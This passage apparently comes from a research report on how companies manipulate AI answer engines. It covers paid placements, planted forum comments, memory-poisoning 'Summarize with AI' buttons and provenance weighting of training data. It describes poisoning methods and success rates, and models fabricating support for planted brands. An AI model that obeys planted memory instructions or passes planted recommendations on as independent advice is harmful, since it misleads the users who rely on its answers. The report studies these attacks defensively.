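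Most of the lists in the field studies promote software to other businesses, so the consumer directive often won't apply. A separate EU directive on misleading and comparative advertising protects business buyers and competitors. Under it, an advertisement that identifies a competitor must objectively compare relevant, verifiable features. A vendor's list of its rivals could well count as such an advertisement, and the vendor would struggle to defend ranking itself first without stating its criteria.

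### Where marketers draw the line

Many marketers consider some of these pages legitimate. Makosiewicz argues that a real SEO conference, with speakers and a date, may be missing from the lists that assistants use because nobody has added it. Publishing a page that describes where the event fits would correct the omission. Makosiewicz advises, "Fill the gap accurately; don't manufacture a ranking," and considers even putting oneself at the top of one's own list unacceptable.

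The agency Grow and Convert discusses its client's product first, because fewer people read further down the page, but tells readers whose product it is. Its policy is not to use numbered rankings, call the client "the best", claim to have tested competitors, or suggest that a third party did the evaluation. One of its articles, on trucking software, focuses on companies that haul bulk goods, whose needs differ from those of other truckers. A vendor that specializes in such customers may well know more about their needs than a general reviewer does. Growth Memo would allow a company to put itself first if outside evidence, such as its position on a review site, supports the claim.

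Grow and Convert's main defense is that readers know they are on a vendor's website and expect a sales pitch. This is reasonable for people who visit the page. But someone who asks an assistant for trucking software may see only a product name and a small link, and will be warned only if the assistant says the recommendation came from the seller.

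## Paid placements and planted recommendations on other people's sites

When the pump maker ranks itself first on its own website, readers can tell from the web address who wrote the list. On a news portal or a forum, the same text looks like someone else's opinion and benefits from the site's reputation. Promoters therefore pay for placements, which are articles published for a client on a site the client doesn't own, usually without an advertising label. They also plant shorter recommendations in user-generated content, such as posts on forums and blog platforms, which any account holder can publish without an editor's approval.

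### Why the host matters

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how much answer engines depend on sites where outsiders can publish. In March 2026, they put 120 questions to ten engines, six of them Chinese, and collected 17,211 citations. Each engine's 20 most-cited domains received between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Baidu's Wenxin) of its citations. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of an engine's ten most-cited domains. The study checked domains rather than pages, so some of the citations may have led to professionally edited text on those sites.

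Some engines also cite their owners' sites far more often than other engines do. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to sites owned by Baidu, almost 14 times the share those sites received from the other engines. ByteDance's Doubao favored ByteDance's sites by nearly as much.

User-generated pages are especially common at the top of search results. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) collected ten results for each of 225 Chinese shopping questions. User-generated pages made up 23.2% of all results but 52.4% of those in first place.

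To compare hosts directly, Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure places. They published one article from each pair on a platform that answer engines often cited and the other on a site that the engines rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform showed up in answers before its counterpart. The most successful of the rarely cited hosts needed 20 articles before any engine picked one up, and a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week even with 40.

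The WordPress site is the closest of these to a company's own website, but an established company's site would probably do better because other sites already link to it. Germain's hot dog ranking, after all, reached Google and ChatGPT from his personal website within a day. Five pairs are too few to estimate how much a good host helps, though the better host had the advantage in all five.

### A network traced from two purchased articles

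Paid placements are hard to study because each one looks like an ordinary article. For *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore bought two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor. The vendor published them through one account on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and one on 360kuai, a content platform run by the search company Qihoo 360. The researchers then used these two accounts to look for others.

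Their method relies on the fact that a placement has to name its client. They collected everything an account had published and had a language model pick out likely client names from the titles. They kept only names that were specific, clearly promoted and rare in ordinary writing, then searched the platforms for other accounts that used them. They accepted an account into the network if it had been active since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signs of coordination:

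- It posted about several of the clients.
- It shared the same or a very similar title with another account for the same client.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

Each accepted account could supply further client names, so the search continued until it turned up few new accounts.

This led to 3,755 accounts on Bilibili, 360kuai and Baidu's publishing platform, Baijiahao. Tang and colleagues collected the articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts with 466,357 placements.

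The researchers inferred the number of placements. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title, and the researchers classified the rest using the title's wording, a trained classifier or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 sampled articles.

The evidence that these accounts belong together is weaker than the rule's precision suggests. In a sample of 72 accounts, an annotator judged that 92.3% of those the rule accepted belonged to the network, but accepting every account would have scored 90.3%, because 65 of the 72 belonged. The rule rejected only two of the seven ordinary accounts. It also can't show that a single company runs the network, since an account could qualify just by posting about two of the clients. On the other hand, the researchers estimate that their search found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts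 their method could reach.

### Accounts with news-style names and few readers

The accounts typically took names that suggested a news outlet or an expert, and reposted news between their placements. Yet the median account on Bilibili had nine followers, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets in the search. About two-thirds of the main Bilibili accounts published a placement as their first article. One account with a news-style name had three followers and had published 915 placements for 44 clients. The answer engine Metaso cited it in response to a question about private hospitals.

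An account doesn't need readers if its articles are meant for search engines and answer engines, though the median account on Baijiahao did have thousands of followers. Most of the clients sold ordinary products and services. Of the placements for about 320 lesser-known clients, 36% promoted consumer goods, 17% health products and 14% financial services.

Rankings and other articles that recommended products rose from 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Like the lists that companies publish on their own sites, these articles put the client at the top, but they appear under another name.

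The main problem for a reader or a model is that the articles look independent of one another. The network published one anti-wrinkle "top ten" 751 times through 215 accounts, with small changes to the title. Some pairs of accounts on different platforms regularly published articles with the same titles, usually about half an hour apart. Five such pages that rank the same brand first represent only one opinion, but experiments with repeated and reworded reports suggest that many models would still treat the repetition as confirmation.

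### How often answer engines used the network's articles

To measure the network's reach, Tang and colleagues asked nine answer engines for recommendations in nine categories that the placements targeted, such as road bikes, face masks and stock advice. In October 2026, they collected the cited pages and calculated the network's share under three increasingly loose definitions. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the 1,580 pages the researchers could retrieve. The share rose to 7.2% with apparent copies on other sites included, and to 20% with any page that named the client also included. The last figure is an upper bound because it includes genuine coverage.

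In a second test, they chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked about each client's product category. They counted how often the answers named the client and how often a leading brand in the same category. The table combines both tests.

| Answer engine | Cited pages by network accounts | Including copies | Including all pages naming the client | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
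|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

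The 4.5% figure mostly reflects one engine. Wenxin cited more than four-fifths of the pages written by network accounts, and it drew 27% of all its citations from Baidu's own Baijiahao. The share for the other eight engines together was about 1%, and they mostly reached the network through copies on other sites. The ChatGPT and Gemini results come from versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so current models may behave differently.

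Overall, the answers named the clients 52% of the time and the category leaders 68% of the time. These figures don't show that the placements caused obscure brands to be named so often. The researchers didn't compare the clients with similar brands that had not paid for placements, or with the same brands before their campaigns, and some of the clients also had genuine coverage. The gap between clients and leaders is also uncertain, because it is based on only 14 questions. The true difference could be anywhere from a 37-point deficit for the clients to a 7-point lead.

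Clients that published more did not appear in more answers. Product category mattered much more. In five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, 79–100% of answers named the client, but in four others, including cat food and air conditioners, at most 17% did. A separate test with 40 other clients also found no relation between the number of placements and the chance of being named. These results weaken the case for buying placements in volume, but they don't rule out that the first few help.

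Answers named a client 59% of the time when they cited a page that named it, compared with 15% when they didn't. Placements could explain this difference, but so could a brand being well known, since web pages and answers would both mention it more often.

### What the answers repeated

The clearest case of an engine repeating the network's claims involved a bicycle brand that network accounts had named in 1,185 placements. Many of these placements described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. When the researchers asked for a ranking of road-bike brands, Wenxin described this hierarchy in two of three attempts. Gemini also repeated the claim, citing a network article on Bilibili. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

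Every engine had encountered the same story, but only some treated it as true. Wenxin's answer would also have passed a check of whether its citations supported its statements, because the cited pages contained the claim.

A public record could outweigh the placements. When Tang and colleagues asked AI models whether two of the clients were reliable, 18% of the 50 answers cited a network article that defended the client. But 19 of the 25 answers about one client, a stock-advisory firm, mentioned that a regulator had penalized it. This fits the experiments in which true statements in training data partly offset false ones. The result covers only one company, though, and most self-published claims have no official record to contradict them.

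The GEO industry advertises itself in the same way. When the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one vendor the network promoted.

### Planting invented topics on the live web

An experiment can establish what the network study could not, because the researchers decide what to publish. Liu and colleagues made up a concept and a product, took a position on an existing debate, and published articles about each on nine platforms in April 2026. The articles contained distinctive phrases or numbers that had not appeared in any engine's answers before, so any that appeared later almost certainly came from the articles.

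The next table shows how many of the ten engines cited the articles within a week. The last two columns cover only the answers from the day an engine first cited them.

| Topic | Engines that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on an existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

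The concept probably did best because it filled a data void, as Germain's ranking had. The opinion had to compete with existing articles. The product was also new, but it may have done worse because people who ask what to buy also get pages about real products. Liu and colleagues note that they could not isolate the cause because the topics differed in several ways at once.

The results for the product also show that engines often cited an article without repeating its distinctive claims. Once an engine had found the articles, more than a third of its answers cited one, but fewer than one in 20 repeated such a claim.

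Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including products, places and foods. Nine of them also appeared in at least one engine's answers, and about half of the engines cited the typical topic. Results varied a lot between engines, and DeepSeek, for instance, never cited any of the articles in the first test.

Publishing more articles brought diminishing returns. Across six further invented topics, the engines' citations rose from 24 for a topic with one article to 128 for a topic with 20. Each topic had a different number of articles, so differences between the topics may explain part of the increase. The number of articles may matter more for a subject that no one else covers than for the established product categories in the network study, where it made no visible difference.

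After 11 days, the researchers deleted the articles from the first test. Citations fell, but several engines kept citing the deleted pages until observation ended four days later. Removing a false claim from the web therefore doesn't immediately remove it from AI answers.

The researchers also bought a placement campaign for an imaging technique they had invented for the test. For $14, the vendor published 13 posts within half an hour, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its details. This shows that such a service can work, but not how often it does, and an invented topic is the easiest kind to promote.

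### Changing what models retrieve

Other researchers changed the retrieved text instead of publishing false claims on the live web. This makes the effect of a planted recommendation easier to measure, but leaves out most of the difficulty of getting the recommendation into the search results.

Luo and Chen took the saved search results for their 225 shopping questions and replaced the main brand on some pages with an invented one, leaving the rest of each page unchanged. They then counted how often 12 models mentioned the invented brand in their answers. Nearly all of these mentions were recommendations. When they changed the top three pages, the mention rate ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the most susceptible model. Larger models were not reliably safer, as Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand about three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash.

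The paper's title is true only under favorable conditions. When a single changed page was in first place, six open models recommended the invented brand in 2% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. With the page in any lower position, they did so in only 1% to 4%. These figures are for electronics and home appliances, which were among the harder categories to manipulate, so one page might have a larger effect in other categories.

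The models were easiest to mislead about subjects they had little reliable knowledge of. With three changed pages, the average rate was 81.7% for restaurants but 22.8% for phones and computers. To test this explanation, Luo and Chen asked models for recommendations without any search results. The more the models agreed on real brands in a category, the harder they were to mislead with invented ones (correlation −0.65). A specialist in industrial pumps would probably find models easier to influence than a phone maker would.

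The main method, swapping names, also gave the invented brand an unusual advantage, because the brand received all the praise on a real page. Adding a promotional paragraph to an otherwise unchanged page is closer to a planted recommendation, and it was the least effective of the three methods on average. Replacing the entire page with an invented review worked better than swapping names in 11 of the 12 models.

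Models sometimes added supporting claims that did not appear on the changed pages. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both did this when recommending an invented brand of screen protector, using phrases such as "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities". A planted name can therefore appear better supported in a model's answer than on the pages where it was planted.

In the two models that Luo and Chen tested with and without reasoning, reasoning before answering raised the rate of recommending the invented brand by 18 and 9 percentage points. Yet when models noticed the invented brand and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they recommended it. Brief reasoning seems to make a model rely more on the planted text without being thorough enough to expose it.

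### Research agents and Reddit

Running many searches may not protect a research agent's report from a single bad page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that three open agent systems often retrieved the same few pages for differently worded questions on the same topic. User-generated pages made up 17–23% of what the agents retrieved, and more than half of these were on Reddit.

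The researchers simulated an outsider's comment by adding a sentence of about 13 words to the search result for one frequently retrieved page. The sentence recommended something that didn't exist. The chance that it reached the final report has two parts:

P(recommended) = P(page retrieved) × P(recommended | page retrieved)

The overall figure for the system Co-STORM was 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31%. Across the three systems, it ranged from 22% to 37%. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 38–51%, which covers only cases where the agent retrieved the changed page.

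When the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of short search results, a longer recommendation at the end still appeared in 18–31% of reports, although it made up at most 4% of the retrieved text. The rate again varied by subject. Among reports whose agent had retrieved the changed page, 30–89% named an invented brunch place, but only 0–30% named an invented cryptocurrency.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current commercial agents. Zhang and colleagues could not test those agents without posting false claims on the live web, so they counted citations instead. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed, although it could read such pages without citing them.

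Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy in late May 2026. They said companies selling these products had been secretly promoting them there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. "Companies are using us for AEO," they wrote, referring to answer engine optimization, another name for GEO.

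This is the moderators' account of the companies' motives, and it doesn't show whether any chatbot's answers changed. But members with honest questions about peptides could no longer start a discussion there, and answer engines lost a source of real users' experiences.

To estimate what such a campaign could achieve, Zhang and colleagues later gave Co-STORM 460 questions about supplements, adapted from related forums, and added a recommendation for a nonexistent compound to one page. The system retrieved that page for 21.5% of the questions and recommended the compound in 10% of its reports. That is still a high rate for a medical product that doesn't exist, but it is much lower than for the earlier topics, mainly because the questions were more varied and fewer of them led to the same page.

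### Enforcement in China

On March 15, 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights program showed a GEO service getting major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product. This took days according to Tang and colleagues, but hours according to Luo and Chen.

Chinese law already required advertising to be identifiable as such. In 2024, the market regulator issued a guide applying this rule to online articles that promote goods without an advertising label. An unlabeled placement can therefore be illegal even if everything in it is true. The regulator has to establish whether readers can recognize the placement as an advertisement, which is much easier than establishing whether a pump is the best on the market.

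On April 30, after the broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. A bulletin on September 2 listed malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning. According to Tang and colleagues, these actions have targeted individual vendors and articles rather than the networks that produce placements.

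The number of accounts in the network they studied that published placements each month did not fall after the broadcast, but their articles changed. Titles with rankings, which the program had used as its example, fell from 50% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common.

The bicycle brand's campaign used rankings until August, then switched to other kinds of articles in the first days of September, just as the regulator's bulletin appeared. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then gave the brand's supposedly real standing. The timing suggests a response to enforcement, but the client may have just ordered something different. A filter trained to recognize "top ten" articles would have missed most of September's placements, even though the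 accounts behind them were mostly the same as before.

### Google's policy on borrowed reputation

Google's policy on content that exploits a host site's ranking, introduced in 2024, applies more directly to placements than to lists on a company's own site. Google can penalize the part of a site that breaks the rule (a "manual action") while the rest of the site keeps its ranking.

According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), the European exception to these penalties followed discussions with the European Commission and began on August 30. If Google succeeds in ranking the section separately, a placement in Europe would gradually lose the ranking advantage it gets from its host site, without a direct penalty. Until then, the same article could rank well in Paris and poorly in New York. Site owners can ask Google to reconsider a penalty, and some can take the dispute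 to mediation.

Google doesn't mention AI answers in this update, but its AI features find pages with the ordinary ranking systems, so a placement that drops in search should also reach them less often. The policy works better against a section of paid articles on a newspaper's site than against a single planted comment in a genuine forum discussion, where a penalty would mostly hurt other people's posts. It also has no direct effect on engines that use a different search index.

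### Instructions to remember a company as trusted

Some companies try to avoid competing for search results by writing to an AI assistant's memory. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot can save facts and preferences from one conversation and use them in later ones. Microsoft (2026) found that companies were exploiting this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

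Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. Its researchers examined 60 days of links from email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen fields, including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some requests included whole paragraphs of marketing copy for the assistant to remember. Ready-made tools let a site owner add such a button with almost no technical knowledge.

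Memory poisoning changes who a claim appears to come from. When a company writes "we are a trusted source" on a web page, a careful model can discount it as the company's claim about itself. Once the claim is in the assistant's memory, the assistant may treat it as the user's own preference. A placement also disguises the source, but it makes the claim look as if it came from an independent third party.

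Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked or how often a recommendation changed as a result. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attacks no longer work on Copilot. Microsoft sells both Copilot and the security software it suggests for finding these links. Each successful attempt affects only the person who clicked, whereas a placement can influence the answers given to anyone who asks. Users can check their assistant's saved memories in its settings and delete any they don't recognize.

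## Weighting training data by its source

Company websites, paid placements and planted comments can all end up in the data used to pretrain future models. Developers can remove text from sources they distrust, keep it but reduce its influence, or label it with its origin so that the model can learn which sources make which claims. Provenance weighting means giving text more or less influence according to who published it and how independent the publisher is of the subject.

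Developers already remove and weight text, but mostly according to how it is written. Olmo 3's pipeline, for example, drops low-scoring pages and repeats high-scoring ones up to seven times. Weighting by source would use the same methods but score pages by where they come from.

### What a weight of 0.2 does

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual text a low probability. The loss for document d is

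ℓ(d) = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

With provenance weighting, developers multiply each document's loss by a weight for its source before adding the losses up:

L = Σ w(source of d) × ℓ(d)

In ordinary training, every document has a weight of 1, and a weight of 0 removes a document. A weight of 0.2 reduces a page's influence on the model to a fifth. Giving a group of pages that weight has roughly the same effect as training on a random fifth of them.

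In the earlier example, 5 of 20 sentences about the pump maker called it a leading firm, and adding 100 sentences with that phrase raised its probability from 25% to 87.5%. If the company wrote the added sentences and each has a weight of 0.2, they count as 20 sentences, and the probability is 25/40, or 62.5%, still far above the original 25%. To bring it down to 30%, the weight would have to be about 0.014.

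If nobody else has written about the company, a lower weight only slows the model's learning. All the text about the company contains the phrase, so the balance point is 100% at any weight above zero. The delay could still matter, because a claim that appears 50 times would count as about 10 exposures, the point at which the small model Lu and Zhang tested was just beginning to learn facts. But the company can offset the delay by publishing five times as much.

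Results from Graf and colleagues also suggest that moderate weights do little against a large campaign. When they cut the added text from 0.1% to 0.01% of training tokens, the gain in preference for the promoted company fell from 18.6 to 9.5 points in their smallest model, but only from 19.0 to 18.7 points in their largest, which has 1.3 billion parameters. These figures are from before instruction tuning, which removed most of the preference. They reduced the number of passages rather than the weight of each, but the two should have similar effects.

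A weight also can't change what the model learns from a sentence. "The company is a leading supplier" pushes the model toward stating the claim as fact, whether the weight is 0.2 or 1. A careful reader would learn only that the company calls itself a leading supplier, and the sentence doesn't push the model toward that reading at either weight.

### Labeling text with its source

A label could make that distinction possible. *Steerable by Design* explains why with a simple formula. (*Steerable by Design* (2026) is about controlling models through extra signals during pretraining.) If f is the source of a text, a model without labels predicts the next token as

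p(next | text) = Σ p(next | text, f) × p(f | text)

The model's prediction is an average over possible sources, weighted by the probability of each. The model has to infer the source from the text, so whoever writes the text controls the inference. Suppose that "leading" is the next word 60% of the time on companies' own pages and 5% of the time in independent reports. If a company writes so soberly that the model assigns only a 20% probability to the text being from a company's own page, the prediction is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5%, or 16%. If the text were correctly labeled with its source, the prediction would be 60% for the company's page and 5% for an independent report, whatever the style. A developer could then ask for answers in the manner of independent reports.

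The most common label in research is the web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They calculated the loss only on the page's text, so the model used the address but did not have to predict it. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. Without this step, a model averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when it had to answer without an address, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model.

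With both stages, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7%. The model trained with addresses needed 160 billion training tokens to reach that score, 33% fewer than the 240 billion an ordinary model needed. The method also improved models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters, although Gao and colleagues had the resources to run each experiment only once.

The addresses also affected the model's answers. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the question came with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% when it came with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. This suggests that the model had learned how writing differs between sites. But an invented address, factquizmaster.com, also raised scores. A company could exploit this by registering a domain that sounds like an independent testing service. Official-sounding names similarly swayed the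 models in the experiments on source preference.

One of the control experiments suggests a partial fix. Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, and the average score was again 56.7%. So a label only needs to show which pages belong together for training to be efficient. Random strings would keep an impostor from benefiting from a good name, but they would also give the model no information about a site it had not seen in training.

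### Which labels help

A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), compared several kinds of label in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With full addresses or finely graded quality scores, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Combining the two brought no further gain in the end, and coarse labels made no noticeable difference.

The coarse labels included the 24 page formats of Wettig and colleagues, one of which is organizations' "About" pages. Of all the labels in these experiments, these came closest to marking text as self-description, and the model's average score was the same as without labels (46.7%). A simple first-party or third-party label would be coarser still, so it might not speed up training either. Its purpose, though, would be to make the model more skeptical of what organizations write about themselves, which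 none of the experiments measured.

There are other reasons not to expect too much. The end of a full address often summarizes the page, so part of the apparent benefit comes from copying, which makes the page's text easier to predict. Fan and colleagues also note that the benefits depend on the setting and the length of the prompt, citing work such as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial grammars. Gao and colleagues did not study what happens after a model is trained to be an assistant.

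*MAPLE* (2026) tested origin labels on news from different countries, where the right answer to a question can depend on the country. Models did modestly but consistently better when pretraining included each article's origin than when only the question did. Most of the signal probably came from the web address, which developers lose when they reduce a corpus to plain text.

### Whether models learn to trust reliable sources

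Labels would be more useful if a model could work out which ones to trust. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) found some evidence of this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking the two, such as that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that contradicted them.

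The researchers then trained the model on new statements with both tags, without any questions and answers. It later answered more questions correctly about the aliases introduced with the reliable tag, although all the new statements were true. The model had learned to take in more from a source that had been right before. The effect was small and came from artificial data. In this experiment, it first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters, although a much smaller model trained from scratch on a simple number task also showed it weakly. On one type of question, statements with a new tag led to even more correct answers than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain.

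They also varied how reliable the tags were. When the trusted tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false statements with that tag than on true statements with the distrusted tag. A paid placement in an otherwise accurate trade magazine could benefit in the same way. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) raises the related concern that reliable metadata can silently control a model's behavior.

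This seems at odds with the finding of Slocum and colleagues that it made little difference which people and institutions their false documents named. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken belief somewhat on some tests. The two results are compatible if a source affects what a model believes only when the source has a track record. The training data repeatedly confirmed or contradicted the tagged claims, which gave the tags a track record that the names in the implanted documents lacked. If this explanation is right, labeling a pump maker's pages would help only if the corpus also contained enough independent text to show how often companies' claims about themselves are wrong.

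Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies to study how low-quality data affects what a model can store. One-eighth of the text was "useful" and covered each person 100 times. The rest was "junk" about 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. Models trained with the junk stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without it. When the researchers started every useful text with a special token, which stood in for a domain name, the models stored half as much as without junk. With the token and 300 exposures to each person, they stored as much as models trained without junk on 100 exposures.

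Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can identify knowledge-rich domains on their own if the training text includes domain names. In their experiments, a token marked the useful text, but the models were not told what it meant. Text counted as useful because its information recurred, not because it was truer than the rest, so a company that repeats its slogans on hundreds of pages could look like a rich source. Highly repetitive junk about only 1,000 people did not harm the models' useful knowledge. Promotional boilerplate may therefore take up little of a model's capacity, and the bigger concern is that the model will treat it as true.

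### Training a model to name its source

If a model could cite where it learned a claim, users could discount the claim themselves. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 artificial documents an identifier and trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on them. They then used half of the documents to train the model to answer questions and cite the document supporting each answer, and tested it on the other half.

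Repeating the identifier after every sentence gave the best results, but it required about 80% more training text. When a model trained this way answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time. It answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. An identifier placed once at the start of the document, where Gao and colleagues put their web addresses, worked poorly for citation.

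To limit the downside, Khalifa and colleagues suggest using identifiers only for sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would exclude the pages where a warning about the source matters most. The experiment also included each fact in only one document, so it can't show which source a model would cite when a company's claim appears on its own site and in 20 reprints. And a model that correctly attributes a claim to the pump maker may still treat the claim as true.

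### Proposals for text written by outsiders

Graf and colleagues proposed three measures against planted comments but did not test any of them. When extracting text from a page, developers could delete the comments or filter them more strictly than the rest of the page. They could use provenance-aware filtering to flag or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare successive crawls of the same page and treat pages with new user-written text as riskier.

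Existing filters are poor at distinguishing pages with planted comments from pages with their original ones. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived filtering, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider this difference significant.

Deleting all comments would also remove third-party evidence, such as a customer's complaint that a pump failed after a month. Comparing crawls would catch new comments but not a claim that has been on a page since its first crawl. None of the three measures would affect what a company publishes on its own website or a placement published as an ordinary article. Graf and colleagues also suggest that site owners require accounts, limit how often people can post and look for repetitive comments, which would reduce the problem before crawling.

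### Why independence is hard to measure

Quality scores don't measure whether a source is independent of the organization it describes. The FineWeb-Edu score, for example, rates educational value, so a company's well-written guide to its own products can score higher than a customer's clumsily written but honest review.

Whether a page or website is independent also depends on the subject. The pump maker is a first-party source on its own awards but a third-party source on a competitor's, though not a disinterested one. A newspaper is a first-party source on its own circulation. A single weight for each domain can't account for this, so developers would need to identify the subject of each passage and work out whether the publisher has a stake in it.

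Comparing a company's name with the web address may be enough to identify an "About" page as the company's own writing. Hidden ownership is much harder to detect. A professional fact checker needed about two minutes to trace minimumwage.com to a public relations firm, using sources outside the site. Software would have to do the same for millions of websites, and it would often find no public record of who owns or pays for them.

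Copied text is a bigger problem. Suppose 30 pages in a corpus mention the pump maker, of which 5 are on its own site, 20 are copies of its press releases on news sites, and 5 are independent. The table shows how much of the text about the company would effectively come from the company itself.

| Rule | Company's text | Independent text | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 25 | 5 | 83% |
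| Weight of 0.2 by web address | 21 | 5 | 81% |
| Removal by web address | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Weight of 0.2 by original author | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Weighting by web address has almost no effect here, and even removing the company's site barely helps. It would also do little about Chinese state media, since only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. Developers could instead weight by original author, using the near-copies they already find during deduplication and giving every copy the weight of the organization that wrote the text. But they would have to know which version came first, and they would miss a thoroughly reworded release.

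Giving every first-party page less weight would also lose accurate information. Suppose the pump maker's address and the flow rates of its pumps appear only on 20 of its own pages. At a weight of 0.2, those pages would count as four exposures, fewer than the small model in Lu and Zhang's experiment usually needed to learn a fact. A model trained with this weighting might know less about the company or guess. Small companies would lose the most, while large ones would lose little because other people publish their details too.

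A better rule would reduce the weight of an organization's claims about its status, partners and recognition, but not of facts it controls. Both often appear on the same page, so developers would have to weight individual sentences. They could do this by scaling the loss for each token rather than each document, but they would first need a reliable way to tell the two kinds of statement apart.

### What laboratories have disclosed

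No laboratory appears to have said publicly that it weights training text by how independent the publisher is of the subject. The closest disclosure is in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun. StepFun put a readable label before each training example, giving its content type, language, domain and source. At first the model learned to predict both the label and the text. StepFun later excluded the label from the loss so that training concentrated on the text.

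This shows that source labels are practical in a full-scale commercial model. But the developers say they use the labels to make learning faster and more efficient, and the labels record where a text came from, not whether its author has a vested interest in the subject.

The missing experiment would take little compute at a small scale, since Graf and colleagues trained each of their largest models in about nine hours on four server nodes. Researchers could invent several hundred companies that all claim an award, add independent pages that confirm the award for half of them and deny it for the rest, and train models with and without weights or labels. If provenance weighting works, the weighted model should affirm the confirmed claims much more often than the denied ones, and still give every company's address correctly.

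## Weighting sources when a model answers from the web

An answer engine has to weigh the pages it retrieves, whatever its model learned in training. The main error is to count dependent pages as independent. Suppose the odds that a pump maker has won a serious award are 1 to 20 before the engine reads anything, and that a page reporting the award has a likelihood ratio of 3. If five independent authors each publish such a page, the odds rise to 3⁵/20, or about 12 to 1, and the probability is 92%. If the company wrote all five, the last four add no evidence, so the odds rise only to 3 to 20 and the probability is 13%.

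Many real cases fall in between. Two trade journalists may both start from the same press release, but one of them also calls the body that grants the award. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for such cases. If the errors of k sources are normally distributed and any two have the correlation ρ, the sources are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

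independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the five pages are worth 2.8 independent pages and the probability in the example is about 51%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 1.7 and it is about 24%. (These are rough figures, because the formula applies to numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no claims.)

### Whether models discount dependent pages

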